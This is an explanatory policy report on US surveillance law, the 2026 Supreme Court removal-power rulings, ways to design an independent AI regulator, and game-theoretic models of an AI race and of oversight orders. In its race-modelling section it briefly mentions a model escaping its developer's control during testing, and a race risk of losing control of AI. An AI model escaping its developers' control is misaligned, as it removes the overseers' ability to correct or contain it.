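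Collection continued anyway because the FISA Court had approved new certifications on 17 March, and the 2008 act keeps existing approvals in force until they expire. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) explains that companies still have to comply and face fines of at least $250,000 a day if they refuse. When Yahoo refused during an earlier gap between surveillance laws in 2008, the court ordered it to hand over the data.

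An expiry date is meant to make the government come back to Congress for permission. Here the law expired about nine months before the surveillance had to stop. The gap weakened reformers' bargaining position, but it also made it easier for members of Congress to vote against renewal, because doing so would not immediately deprive the president of a source that contributes to more than 60 percent of his daily intelligence briefing.

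Senator Wyden's promise concerned an opinion that the FISA Court wrote on 17 March. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) says the judge found serious problems with the filtering tools that agencies use to look for people who have communicated with foreign targets. POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now* says the opinion reportedly describes improper searches for Americans' information at the FBI, the CIA and the NSA. Senate Intelligence Committee leaders asked the administration to release the opinion within 15 days so senators could use it in the debate. The administration missed that date and then the legal deadline of 13 September. The opinion was still secret in late October, when *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accused the administration of breaking the law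 to conceal misconduct.

Defenders of Section 702 also have evidence. In March, Rep. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it the country's "most rigorously overseen" foreign intelligence tool (Office of Rep. Jim Himes, 2026). He cited 56 reforms in 2024 and "zero evidence of intentional abuse" since then. By the government's count, FBI searches for Americans fell from about three million in 2021 to fewer than 6,000 in 2024. But Himes made his statement before the Justice Department gave Congress the new opinion in April. If agents used the filtering tools to find Americans without recording a search, the official count would be too low. The public cannot check this while the opinion stays secret.

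Several bodies could still check how the agencies use Section 702 in late 2026:

- The FISA Court keeps its authority over the existing certifications, so it can still order changes.
- The congressional intelligence committees can read the secret opinion, but they cannot release it on their own authority without a difficult and rarely used procedure.
- Justice Department lawyers and the agencies' own staff review searches. However, the FBI closed its internal auditing office for surveillance in 2025, according to press reports.
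- The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2025 that the FBI's compliance had improved but that oversight from inside and outside the bureau "is nevertheless critical", as quoted in California Insider's *Spy Power Set to Lapse Amid Standoff Over Trump's Intel Pick*.

The privacy board was designed to give the public an outside view of secret surveillance, but it lost its quorum in the year before the renewal debate.

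Judges also disagree about whether the Constitution requires a warrant before the FBI searches surveillance data for information about an American. An appeals court suggested in 2019 that it might, and a trial judge in New York ruled in December 2024 that it generally does, but the FISA Court has rejected the argument, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*. In the New York case, the defendant's lawyers could argue against the government. Critics of one-sided hearings would expect this disagreement, though one example cannot prove that hearing both sides changed the result.

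In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Democratic majority, more likely to demand reforms, took office. Two senior Democrats, Himes and Senator Mark Warner, supported a quick renewal (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The law was still lapsed on 4 December (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

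If Congress does nothing, the certifications expire in March 2027 and the government will generally need a separate court order for each target it monitors through American companies. In June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap left by the law. Presidents already regulate much spying outside the country by executive order. But if such an order covered surveillance inside the United States that FISA requires the court to approve, Trump would have to claim the power to bypass the court, as Bush did in 2001.

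## What US courts protect after June 2026

For most of a century, Congress protected regulators with for-cause removal rules. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), on grounds that apply to most other regulators. The same day it kept the protection for the Federal Reserve.

### The end of for-cause protection

The FTC polices unfair competition and consumer deception. Its five members serve seven-year terms, and by law a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

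Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), in which the Court ruled unanimously that President Franklin Roosevelt had broken the law by firing a conservative FTC member without a stated cause. The justices reasoned that the FTC exercised no executive power and mainly helped Congress by investigating and reporting, and the courts by recommending remedies. Judges at first applied the decision broadly to protect multimember boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), and Congress created dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

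Six justices overruled it in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone. Officers who use that power act for the president, who answers to voters for what they do and so must be free to remove them. The test is therefore whether a body exercises executive power. Roberts found that the FTC does so in three ways:

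- It makes rules with the force of law.
- It investigates companies and decides cases against them itself.
- It sues companies in court on behalf of the United States.

A for-cause removal rule would almost certainly not protect the members of a commission that set safety standards for frontier models, ruled on applications and fined developers.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed out that other protections depend on limits on the president's power to fire members. Without those limits, a president can get around a requirement for members from both parties by firing everyone from the other party, and can cut short any fixed term. The FTC had two members left when she wrote.

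Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about what would happen to the agencies' powers. When the Court finds a removal rule unconstitutional, it usually strikes down the rule and leaves the agency in place. The president then controls all the powers Congress gave the agency when it expected the agency to be independent. Congress can take those powers back only by passing a new law, which the president can veto.

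This makes a strong AI regulator riskier to create. A commission that could block a frontier model would let the president block the models of disfavored companies and approve those of friends. Gorsuch described a similar danger, that any business out of favor with the White House might now face several agencies acting together.

Mark MacCarthy, who writes about the regulation of technology companies, thinks the ruling changes little. The opinions contain some evidence for this. Gorsuch noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, never had a written rule limiting the removal of its commissioners but was independent in practice. Sotomayor observed that presidents already chose the FTC's chair and influenced its budget, and that its priorities shifted from one administration to the next.

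But a president who changes an agency's priorities by choosing its chair still has to tolerate members who disagree, as Truman had to tolerate Marriner Eccles at the Federal Reserve. After *Slaughter*, a president can remove such members from most agencies as soon as they disagree. The custom that protected the SEC also developed when presidents expected courts to protect similar officials.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

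In August 2025 Bill Pulte, the housing official whom Trump later chose as acting intelligence director, accused Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. He said she had claimed two homes as her main residence in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Within half an hour Trump demanded her resignation on social media, and five days later he became the first president to try to fire a Fed governor.

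A trial judge ordered the Fed to keep Cook in office while she challenged the dismissal. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices refused to suspend that order. They reached four conclusions about the Fed's for-cause rule:

- Courts can review whether the president had a valid cause.
- The cause must be substantial. It has to show that the governor is unfit for the job, and cannot be an excuse to find a "more congenial" replacement.
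- Before a final decision, the governor must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline.
- A court can keep the governor in office while the case continues.

These rules give Cook much more than Judge Reyes gave the dismissed inspectors general. Reyes thought proper notice would only have delayed their removal, whereas Roberts insisted that Cook get a chance to respond even though her answer might not change the president's mind.

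The ruling was provisional, and the justices did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud or whether fraud before taking office would be sufficient cause. Trump may try again to fire her if he follows the procedure. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* noted that the Court left open what would justify a future dismissal.

Roberts defended the constitutionality of the Fed's for-cause rule because Justice Clarence Thomas had disputed it, though the government had not. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money to pay its army that the currency became almost worthless. It then chartered a bank whose directors answered to private shareholders. The First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, had a similar structure. Alexander Hamilton, who designed the First Bank, wanted private directors who could resist "the temptations of momentary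 exigencies". Roberts concluded that the founders had deliberately kept money out of the president's control, and that the Fed continues this tradition.

The historical argument is weaker than Roberts suggests. Thomas objected that the early banks ran their own business and had no power to regulate anyone else. He also noted that Paul Warburg, an architect of the Fed, took the German Reichsbank as his model, calling it "the most perfect organization of its kind" in 1907, when the German chancellor still headed it.

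Just Security's *The Federal Reserve Exception to the Slaughter Rule* adds that the early banks resembled the Fed's 12 regional banks more than the Board of Governors in Washington, which is a government commission that regulates banks by law. Sotomayor pointed out that the Fed can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, which makes it look much like the FTC. She also asked why only monetary policy should be free from political interference when the same reasoning could apply to other work.

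Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave a more practical reason, that even temporary doubt about the Fed's independence could cause turmoil in the US and world economies. Just Security concludes that fear of such turmoil, rather than history, drove the result. The votes fit that explanation, since only Roberts and Kavanaugh fully accepted both rulings. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined *Slaughter*, said the exception was in "serious tension" with it.

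An AI overseer could not easily claim either justification. It has no counterpart from the 1790s, and firing an AI commissioner would probably not frighten bond investors. Congress could not safely place the overseer inside the Fed either, because Roberts declined in a footnote to approve any new regulatory powers for the Fed that have little to do with monetary policy.

### What Congress could still build

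Roberts accepted that some bodies created by Congress have no executive power, and gave the Boy Scouts of America and Georgetown University as examples. He also left some questions about government bodies undecided. Congress therefore has several possible ways to create an AI overseer that a president could not dismiss at will.

A protected panel could examine frontier models and publish its findings under the reasoning of an earlier case that Roberts cited. In that case, the Court treated investigating and informing as possible help for Congress rather than executive work. But the FTC's investigations counted as executive when the agency used them to enforce rules, so a panel that judged whether developers had complied with the law would risk losing that protection. Sotomayor thinks the ruling may even reach the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone.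 The pending case over the privacy board, which can only advise, may show whether she is right.

**An office serving Congress.** Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, does this. An AI office of this kind would have the firmest legal basis, but it could not block a release. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court struck down a law that let the head of the GAO decide on budget cuts the president had to carry out, because Congress could remove that official. An earlier case also prevents Congress from giving one of its committees a veto over an agency's decisions. Congress would also control the office's funding, so a majority that saw AI development as a race could weaken it without the president's help.

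Federal judges with lifetime appointments have the strongest protection. Congress could require developers to apply to a special court before releasing a model, as intelligence agencies apply to the FISA Court. But federal judges normally decide legal disputes, and opponents would argue that licensing a product is the executive's job. Congress could instead create a specialist court like the Tax Court, whose judges serve fixed terms. Roberts did not decide whether such judges are protected, and Sotomayor could not see how to reconcile protecting them with his view that agencies use executive power when they decide cases. Either court would also need someone to act against a developer that released a model without permission. Roberts considers the choice to sue for the government a core executive power, so the president's lawyers could decline to sue.

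**A private body under a public agency.** FINRA, the private organization that regulates US brokers, enforces its own rules and federal securities law under the SEC's supervision. The president does not appoint or dismiss its officers. But courts generally allow private bodies to help regulate only if a public agency can overrule them. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. After *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the SEC's members at will. Closer agency supervision therefore makes a private body easier to defend in court but also gives the president more control over it.

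**State regulators.** A president cannot dismiss state officials, and states can enforce their own AI laws unless federal law overrides them. Congress can pass such a law, and Trump has already sought to stop state regulation in the name of the AI race. Congress could also ask states to enforce a federal law, but it cannot order them to. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court struck down a law that required local police to run background checks on gun buyers. Justice Antonin Scalia objected partly because the law took enforcement out of the president's control. After *Slaughter*, a company might make the same objection to a federal law that relied mainly on willing states.

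Congress could also try to protect an agency's technical staff, whatever happens to its leaders. An 1886 precedent allows removal protections for some lower-ranking officials, and *Slaughter* did not overrule it. But the law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give Trump direct control over almost all federal employees. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule had already moved tens of thousands of positions into a category with less protection.

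None of these arrangements would create an overseer equivalent to a central bank. The most legally secure options mostly limit the overseer to gathering evidence, while those that let it stop a release depend on a court, a supervised private body or the states.

### When judges accept a security argument

A president who cannot get an overseer's approval might try to use emergency powers instead. The leading case on such powers is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, which he argued would endanger the troops. Congress had considered giving presidents this power in 1947 but decided against it. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman less than two months after the seizure.

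Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case became the usual test of presidential power. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has not addressed it, and at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress. The president can then win only by relying on a constitutional power that Congress cannot limit.

As Sotomayor pointed out, the only example Jackson gave in *Youngstown* of presidential power at its "lowest ebb" was *Humphrey's Executor*. Under *Slaughter*, the president would now win that case, because Congress cannot limit his power to dismiss most officials. The rest of Jackson's test survives, and Roberts cited *Youngstown* as proof that presidents are not all-powerful. If Congress banned the release of uncertified frontier models, a president could not lift the ban just by declaring that the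 country was in a race. But he could dismiss the officials who refused to certify a model and appoint others who would.

The Court also held the president to the wording of a law in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs on most countries under a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports in response to a foreign threat. The Court ruled that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs, so it did not need to decide whether the emergencies were real. Trump then turned to another trade law, which allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for 150 days unless Congress extends them.

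Judges defer more readily when Congress has let the president decide whether a threat exists. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld limits on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. The law let the president suspend entry whenever he found that it would harm US interests, and the majority gave Trump's finding great weight. Courts would probably defer in the same way if an AI law allowed an exemption whenever the president found it necessary for national security.

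Security arguments also matter when a court decides what to order. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted the Navy to study the effects of sonar on whales before continuing its training off southern California. A trial judge allowed the training but ordered the Navy to turn off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to reduce its power in certain water conditions. The Supreme Court lifted both restrictions. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, relied on senior officers' statements that the restrictions would make it harder to train crews to find quiet submarines. The Court did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law, and Roberts acknowledged that military interests do not always prevail.

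In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), by contrast, the Court stopped a nearly finished dam to protect a small fish. The Endangered Species Act flatly prohibited federal agencies from destroying the fish's habitat, and the justices refused to weigh that ban against the money already spent. Congress responded the same year by creating the committee that granted the Gulf of Mexico exemption in 2026. The dam had no military purpose, so the case does not prove that a court would enforce an equally clear ban against the Navy.

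For AI, a flat ban on using an uncertified model would be easier to enforce than a duty to study the model's risks before using it. Even with a ban, the Pentagon could argue that a court should let it use the model during a lawsuit. It could support that argument with a general's sworn statement that a delay would leave the country exposed to China, which is close to the kind of evidence that persuaded Chief Justice Roberts in *Winter*.

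## Applying the fiscal dominance model to an AI regulator

A president who insists that any delay would leave the country exposed to China puts an AI regulator in much the same position as a central bank whose government has already decided how much to borrow. Strategic dominance is the regulator's version of fiscal dominance. The government first sets the pace of a strategic program, and safety decisions have to fit it. The 18-month deadline that Trump gave the nuclear regulator in 2025 comes close to strategic dominance.

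Sargent and Wallace wrote only about money and debt. Applying their model to an AI regulator is an analogy rather than a published result. The payoffs and the four-month example below are illustrations, not estimates.

### From deficits to release schedules

| Fiscal dominance | Strategic dominance |
|---|---|
| The government fixes its deficits | The government fixes a schedule, such as a new frontier model every three months |
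| The public will hold only so much debt | The country has only so much lead over its rival |
| Once debt reaches the limit, the central bank has to create money | Once the lead runs out, the regulator has to approve models it would otherwise refuse |
| Prices rise | The risk of a serious accident rises |

In the original model's "unpleasant" result, a central bank that resists for ten years and then gives in faces higher inflation. An AI regulator's resistance can also make the eventual outcome worse. Suppose the regulator blocks three models in a row and then gives in. The developer has kept working, so the country goes straight to the fourth model without any experience of using the first three, which makes that step riskier. A regulator that expects to lose eventually may do better to bargain for conditions on each release.

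### Who gives way

Suppose a frontier model is due for release and the regulator has doubts about it. The government can keep its schedule or relax it. The regulator can insist on a full review or give way. In each cell below, the first number is the government's payoff and the second is the regulator's.

| | Regulator holds | Regulator gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds** | 0, 0 (open conflict) | 3, 1 (release on time, doubts unresolved) |
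| **Government relaxes** | 1, 3 (release after a full review) | 2, 2 (short delay, partial review) |

Like the Fed's contest with the Treasury, this is a game of chicken, in which each side would rather yield than fight. If the government convinces the regulator that it will not change the schedule, the regulator does best to give way, because yielding gives it a payoff of 1 and fighting gives it 0. If the regulator commits first, the government relaxes the schedule for the same reason.

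A government can commit itself by signing defence contracts that depend on the next model, or by announcing a date, as Trump did for the test reactors. A regulator can commit itself by publishing its standards in advance and saying which test results will lead it to refuse certification. The regulator's position is stronger if the law bans the release of any uncertified model, because the government then needs the regulator to act.

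The most important number in the table is the government's payoff from open conflict. If a president can dismiss the regulator with few consequences, that payoff might be 2 instead of 0. The government then does better by keeping to its schedule whatever the regulator does, and the regulator gives way. Any payoff above 1 has this effect. Legal protections keep the payoff low, but after *Slaughter* American law gives most regulators much less protection.

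The outcome also depends on the regulator's payoff. Commissioners who would rather be fired than approve a dangerous model will hold out regardless, and a government that fears a public fight will then relax its schedule. Something like this happened in 1951, when Marriner Eccles stayed at the Federal Reserve to fight Truman. If both sides would rather fight than yield, the government openly overrides the regulator.

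### A four-month lead

Suppose American developers are four months ahead of their Chinese rivals, and both finish a new model every three months. An American regulator reviews each model for one month before release, while the Chinese developers release theirs immediately.

If the American developers work on the next model during the review, every release comes a month late, but they still finish the next model on time. If they have to stop work during each review, every cycle takes four months instead of three.

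| American model | Lead at release if development continues | Lead at release if development stops |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 months | 3 months |
| Second | 3 months | 2 months |
| Third | 3 months | 1 month |
| Fourth | 3 months | None |
| Fifth | 3 months | China is 1 month ahead |

A review that only delays release therefore causes a one-month lag that does not grow over time. Officials who say that review would mean losing the race have to show that it would also stop or slow development.

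They may be able to show this in some cases. Developers earn money and learn from users after a release, and they use their newest models to help build the next ones, so a rule that also covered internal use would slow them down. An understaffed regulator could also slow them down. If developers finished a model every three weeks, and the regulator could review only one at a time and took four weeks on each, every model would wait a week longer than the one before, and within a year the delay would exceed the original lead.

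Reviewing only releases also leaves developers free to build and use models that nobody outside has checked. That is acceptable if the main danger is criminals misusing a public model, but the review may come too late if the danger is a model escaping its developer's control during testing. On the other hand, the armed forces could try a model in a secure setting while the review continues, so delaying public release need not delay defence work.

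### The race model

The four-month example takes the developers' caution as given. In a race they may also cut corners, a problem that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reduced to a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the model has these parts:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
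- Each team chooses its level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). This is its only choice.
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- Enmity, *e*, runs from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*.

A team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to win, but winning becomes more dangerous. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. The formulas give these risks for μ = 1:

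| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk in every column. More teams do too, although they can lower it when skill matters more and each team knows only its own capability. Information raises the risk because a team takes more chances when it knows that it is weak, or that it leads but has a close rival. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

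Framing AI development as a race increases enmity, *e*. For officials who regard a Chinese success as no better than a disaster, *e* is 1, which raises the risk for two teams from zero to 50 percent in the safest column. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

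The model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. Take two teams with full enmity, μ = 1, and no information about capability. Suppose a law makes one team raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other team can see this. The other team's best reply is to raise its own safety to about 0.65, because it can now take fewer risks and still be the favorite. The regulated team's chance of finishing first falls from 50 to 41 percent, but the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 31 percent, so its chance of winning safely rises from 25 to 31 percent. If the law applied to both teams, the risk would fall to 25 percent.

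In this version, a country gains by restraining itself first, even if it strongly wants to avoid losing. This result holds only if the rival sees the restraint and believes in it, which is another reason to make a regulator hard to override.

### Newer models

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses to let safety knowledge catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

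A simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three zones when each developer is either always safe or always unsafe. Only unsafe development is stable if it carries less than about a 52 percent chance of losing everything, and only safe development is stable if that chance is above about 92 percent. Real developers may never face a danger that large and obvious.

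Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, the opposite of its effect in the 2013 model. When progress is hidden, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. A review that delays only a model's release keeps the model hidden for longer, unless the regulator reports what it has seen.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the gain from slowing down. The model follows three companies from AI that automates much of their engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing, they get there in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research they take 69 months, and the chance is 4.1 percent. These figures come from a scenario rather than a forecast, but the comparisons between policies are useful:

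- If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the reduction in risk is much smaller.
- Safety audits that leave companies free to choose their speed do not slow the race.
- If every company had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety research, instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would still be 53.6 percent.

This qualifies the four-month example. A regulator that reviews only releases does little to shorten the lead, but it also removes little of the danger if most of the danger comes from the speed of development.

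### The size of the American lead

The best measures of the lead are in months. According to the research group Epoch AI, American developers built every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the Chinese model about eight months behind in April 2026.

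The race looks closer when the gap is given as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for a gap of 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence for a gap of 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October. A small difference in scores can still represent months of work, so these figures do not contradict the estimates in months.

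The lead also varies by skill. British and American government testers examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

Its successor was more competitive in general tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave the October model a score of 55 and ranked it fourth overall. By December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put its score on the same company's index at 46 to 47, which was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders.

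A lead of four to eight months fits most of this evidence, so the four-month example is fairly cautious. But every figure comes from comparing models that outsiders can test, and developers may have stronger unreleased models.

### The Regulation Sacrifice and the case for speed

Abiri disputes the assumption behind the "Regulation Sacrifice" that a lead won through speed will last. The top American model's advantage in one popular ranking, Abiri points out, shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times China's computing capacity for AI and far more private investment. Knowledge spreads through published models, thefts and researchers who change jobs.

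Epoch AI's figures support only part of this. Chinese developers have matched each American advance within months, but American developers have kept producing new ones, so the lead has persisted. A short lead leaves less time for review, but rapid catching up also gives a country that falls behind a better chance of recovering.

Abiri also doubts that rules slow developers much. His examples include a British scheme for testing new financial products under supervision, which cut the time to authorization by 40 percent, and American drug approvals, whose median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after companies began paying fees for faster reviews. The examples show that a well-funded regulator can work faster, but the drug reviews still took a median of 9.9 months, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI. A single review of that length might end the lead if development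 had to stop for it.

His third argument is that racing ahead may harm security by giving rivals the same dangerous capabilities a few months later, while the country's own safeguards remain weak. He expects the damage to come first from cyberattacks and disinformation, then from easier access to biological weapons, and eventually from AI that nobody can control.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the AI race paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, doubts that China is the unregulated competitor that race framing assumes. According to Abiri, he calls China's 2023 rules for generative AI "quite heavy-handed" and notes that a security assessment held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months. But Abiri also reports that China dropped a plan to license all such systems, and that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. Chinese developers do face oversight, but this evidence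 does not establish how much it slows them now.

Supporters of faster AI development reply that China would not match American restraint. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, complained that Biden's AI order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of this argument to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. A lead in hacking ability also has defensive value, because the country with the better models can find and repair weaknesses in its own systems first.

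The best argument for speed is that the past may be a poor guide to how long a lead lasts. If AI takes over AI research, progress will accelerate, and a gap of a few months will mean a much larger difference in capability. In Gan's scenario, the first half of the capability gains takes about 15 months and the second half only three. A rival four months behind would have made less than half the gains when the leader finished. A government that expects this has good reason to value every month.

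In the same scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. A review would therefore be most useful just when a delay would do the most harm. Abiri has the better argument about ordinary releases today, because reviewing them need not stop development. His evidence is much less informative about a period of rapid acceleration, when both sides would have more at stake.

### Where the analogy fails

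The debt equation is a matter of accounting, but no similar constraint forces a country to release a model by a certain date. A country that releases late may fall behind, but how much that matters depends on judgments about its rival. Strategic dominance therefore depends much more on what officials believe than fiscal dominance does.

Those beliefs are hard to check because a lead is harder to measure than a debt. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by eight points on its index, or four months. At the index's trend of 14 points a year since late 2024, eight points would be almost seven months. Progress in 2026 was probably faster than that trend, which would explain the difference. If one organization's figures can support two estimates, a government can easily choose the more alarming one. An overseer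 without access to intelligence would also struggle to dispute a classified estimate.

Lost safety is harder to see than rising prices. A regulator that approves too much may look successful for years, until there is an accident. Regulators also usually cannot prove that a refusal prevented an accident, so they have difficulty winning the kind of public support that protected the Bundesbank.

An AI regulator's mistakes are also harder to reverse. A central bank that has let inflation rise can raise interest rates, though some people lose their jobs as a result. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies.

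One difference might help the regulator. A government's deficit depends mostly on its own taxes and spending, whereas its AI release schedule is a response to what a rival is doing. If Washington and Beijing agreed to slow down and each could verify that the other was complying, the government would have less reason to keep to its schedule, and the regulator could refuse a model without a conflict with the government.

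## Frontier AI oversight in the United States, 2025 to 2026

The United States had no independent AI regulator in 2025 and 2026, so the Trump administration had no such body to override. The president and his appointees decided how closely to watch frontier models. They usually cited the race with China as a reason to leave developers alone, but in June 2026 they cited national security when they forced two models off the market.

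### Removing the Biden rules

President Biden's AI order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government when they were training one and to share the results of their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. The order gave no one the power to block a model's release. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he signed an order that made American dominance in AI the goal.

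In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its mandate moved from safety toward national security and competitiveness, according to Mindburn. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained at the time that officials had long used regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI still tested models, but only when their developers agreed.

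The AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed in July. It directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding, and it ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past actions against AI companies. Alongside these deregulatory measures, the plan also called for more testing of models for national-security risks, as the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* notes.

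The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws opened by linking American leadership in AI to "national and economic security and dominance across many domains" (Broadband Breakfast, *Conceptual Redline of Draft AI Executive Order and Final Order*). A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. By the end of the year, Trump had removed the federal reporting requirements and was trying to stop the states from creating their own.

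### The May draft and the June order

The administration reconsidered in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in bank executives to warn them. Kevin Hassett, the head of the White House economic council, suggested licensing AI models the way the government approves new medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

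The White House settled on a much milder plan, a voluntary review before release, and invited the heads of the main AI companies to a signing on 21 May. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump told reporters that the country was leading China and that he didn't "want to do anything that's going to get in the way". He worried that the order "could have been a blocker" (The Washington Times, 2026).

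David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called him to argue against the draft executive order. Sacks reportedly told Trump that the companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might become mandatory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly spoke to Trump as well. The industry was divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they supported the draft, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Trump's supporters were also divided, as Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had asked for mandatory testing days earlier.

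Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, in private on 2 June. Gizmodo had printed the leaked draft in full in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, so the two texts can be compared.

| | Draft of May 2026 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners" | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
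| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | The same |
| Who decides that a model is covered | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | The same |
| Mandatory licensing | The text says it authorizes none | The same |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult its standards institute directly | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the institute |

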